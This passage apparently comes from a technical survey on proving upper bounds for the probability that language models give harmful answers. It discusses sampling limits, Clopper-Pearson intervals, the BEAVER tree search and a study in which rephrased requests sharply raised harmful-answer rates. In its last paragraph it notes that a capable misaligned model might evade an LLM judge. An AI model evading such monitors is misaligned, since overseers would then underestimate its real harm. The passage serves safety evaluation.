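Repeating the whole procedure would give a valid interval, because the total weight is always 1, so each estimate lies between 0 and 1. But with R independent repetitions, the 95% upper limit cannot fall below about 3/R, whereas plain sampling of the same N·R responses could give 3/(N·R). Without a smaller proved bound on the estimate, splitting makes the guaranteed upper limit worse even if it makes the estimate more accurate.

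### Orders and reduced models for text

A reduced model for text would have to merge texts with similar chances of failure, but texts with similar meanings can have very different chances. Angell and colleagues had another language model rephrase each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safety training. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer to one request rose from 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.45 under the worst rephrasing. A reduced model that merged these two versions would need a value of at least 0.45 for both, so the weight bound for the original wording would be more than 2,000 times p.

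An order on texts has the same weakness as an order on the states of a car. A more explicit request may look worse in every respect, yet the agent may be more likely to refuse it.

### Guaranteed limits for language models

Some work does give guaranteed upper limits, using plain sampling or enumeration. *Lumos* (2025) lets the user describe a distribution of test cases in a small programming language, then applies the Clopper-Pearson formula to independent samples. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same interval, whose lower end is usually 0 for a model with safety training. It then steers generation towards harmful outputs to get a higher lower limit that is still rigorous. An upper limit from N plain samples is still about 3/N or more.

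*BEAVER* (2025) builds a tree of possible responses instead of sampling them, and records the exact probability of each branch. At any moment, some branches have ended in acceptable responses, some have ended in violations and the rest are incomplete. The probability of a violation is at most the total probability of the violating and incomplete branches. This bound holds with certainty for the given model and prompt.

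However, to prove that violations have a probability below 10⁻⁶, the search must classify responses that account for all but a millionth of the total probability. If a model chose between two equally likely tokens at each of 100 steps, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ equally likely responses, and the search would have to examine nearly all of them unless it could classify many branches before reaching their ends.

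All these limits also depend on how the analyst recognises a failure. Angell and colleagues use a language model as a judge, but note that such judges make mistakes and that a capable misaligned model might evade detection. A guaranteed interval would then cover the probability that the judge reports harm, which may be lower than the actual probability of harm.
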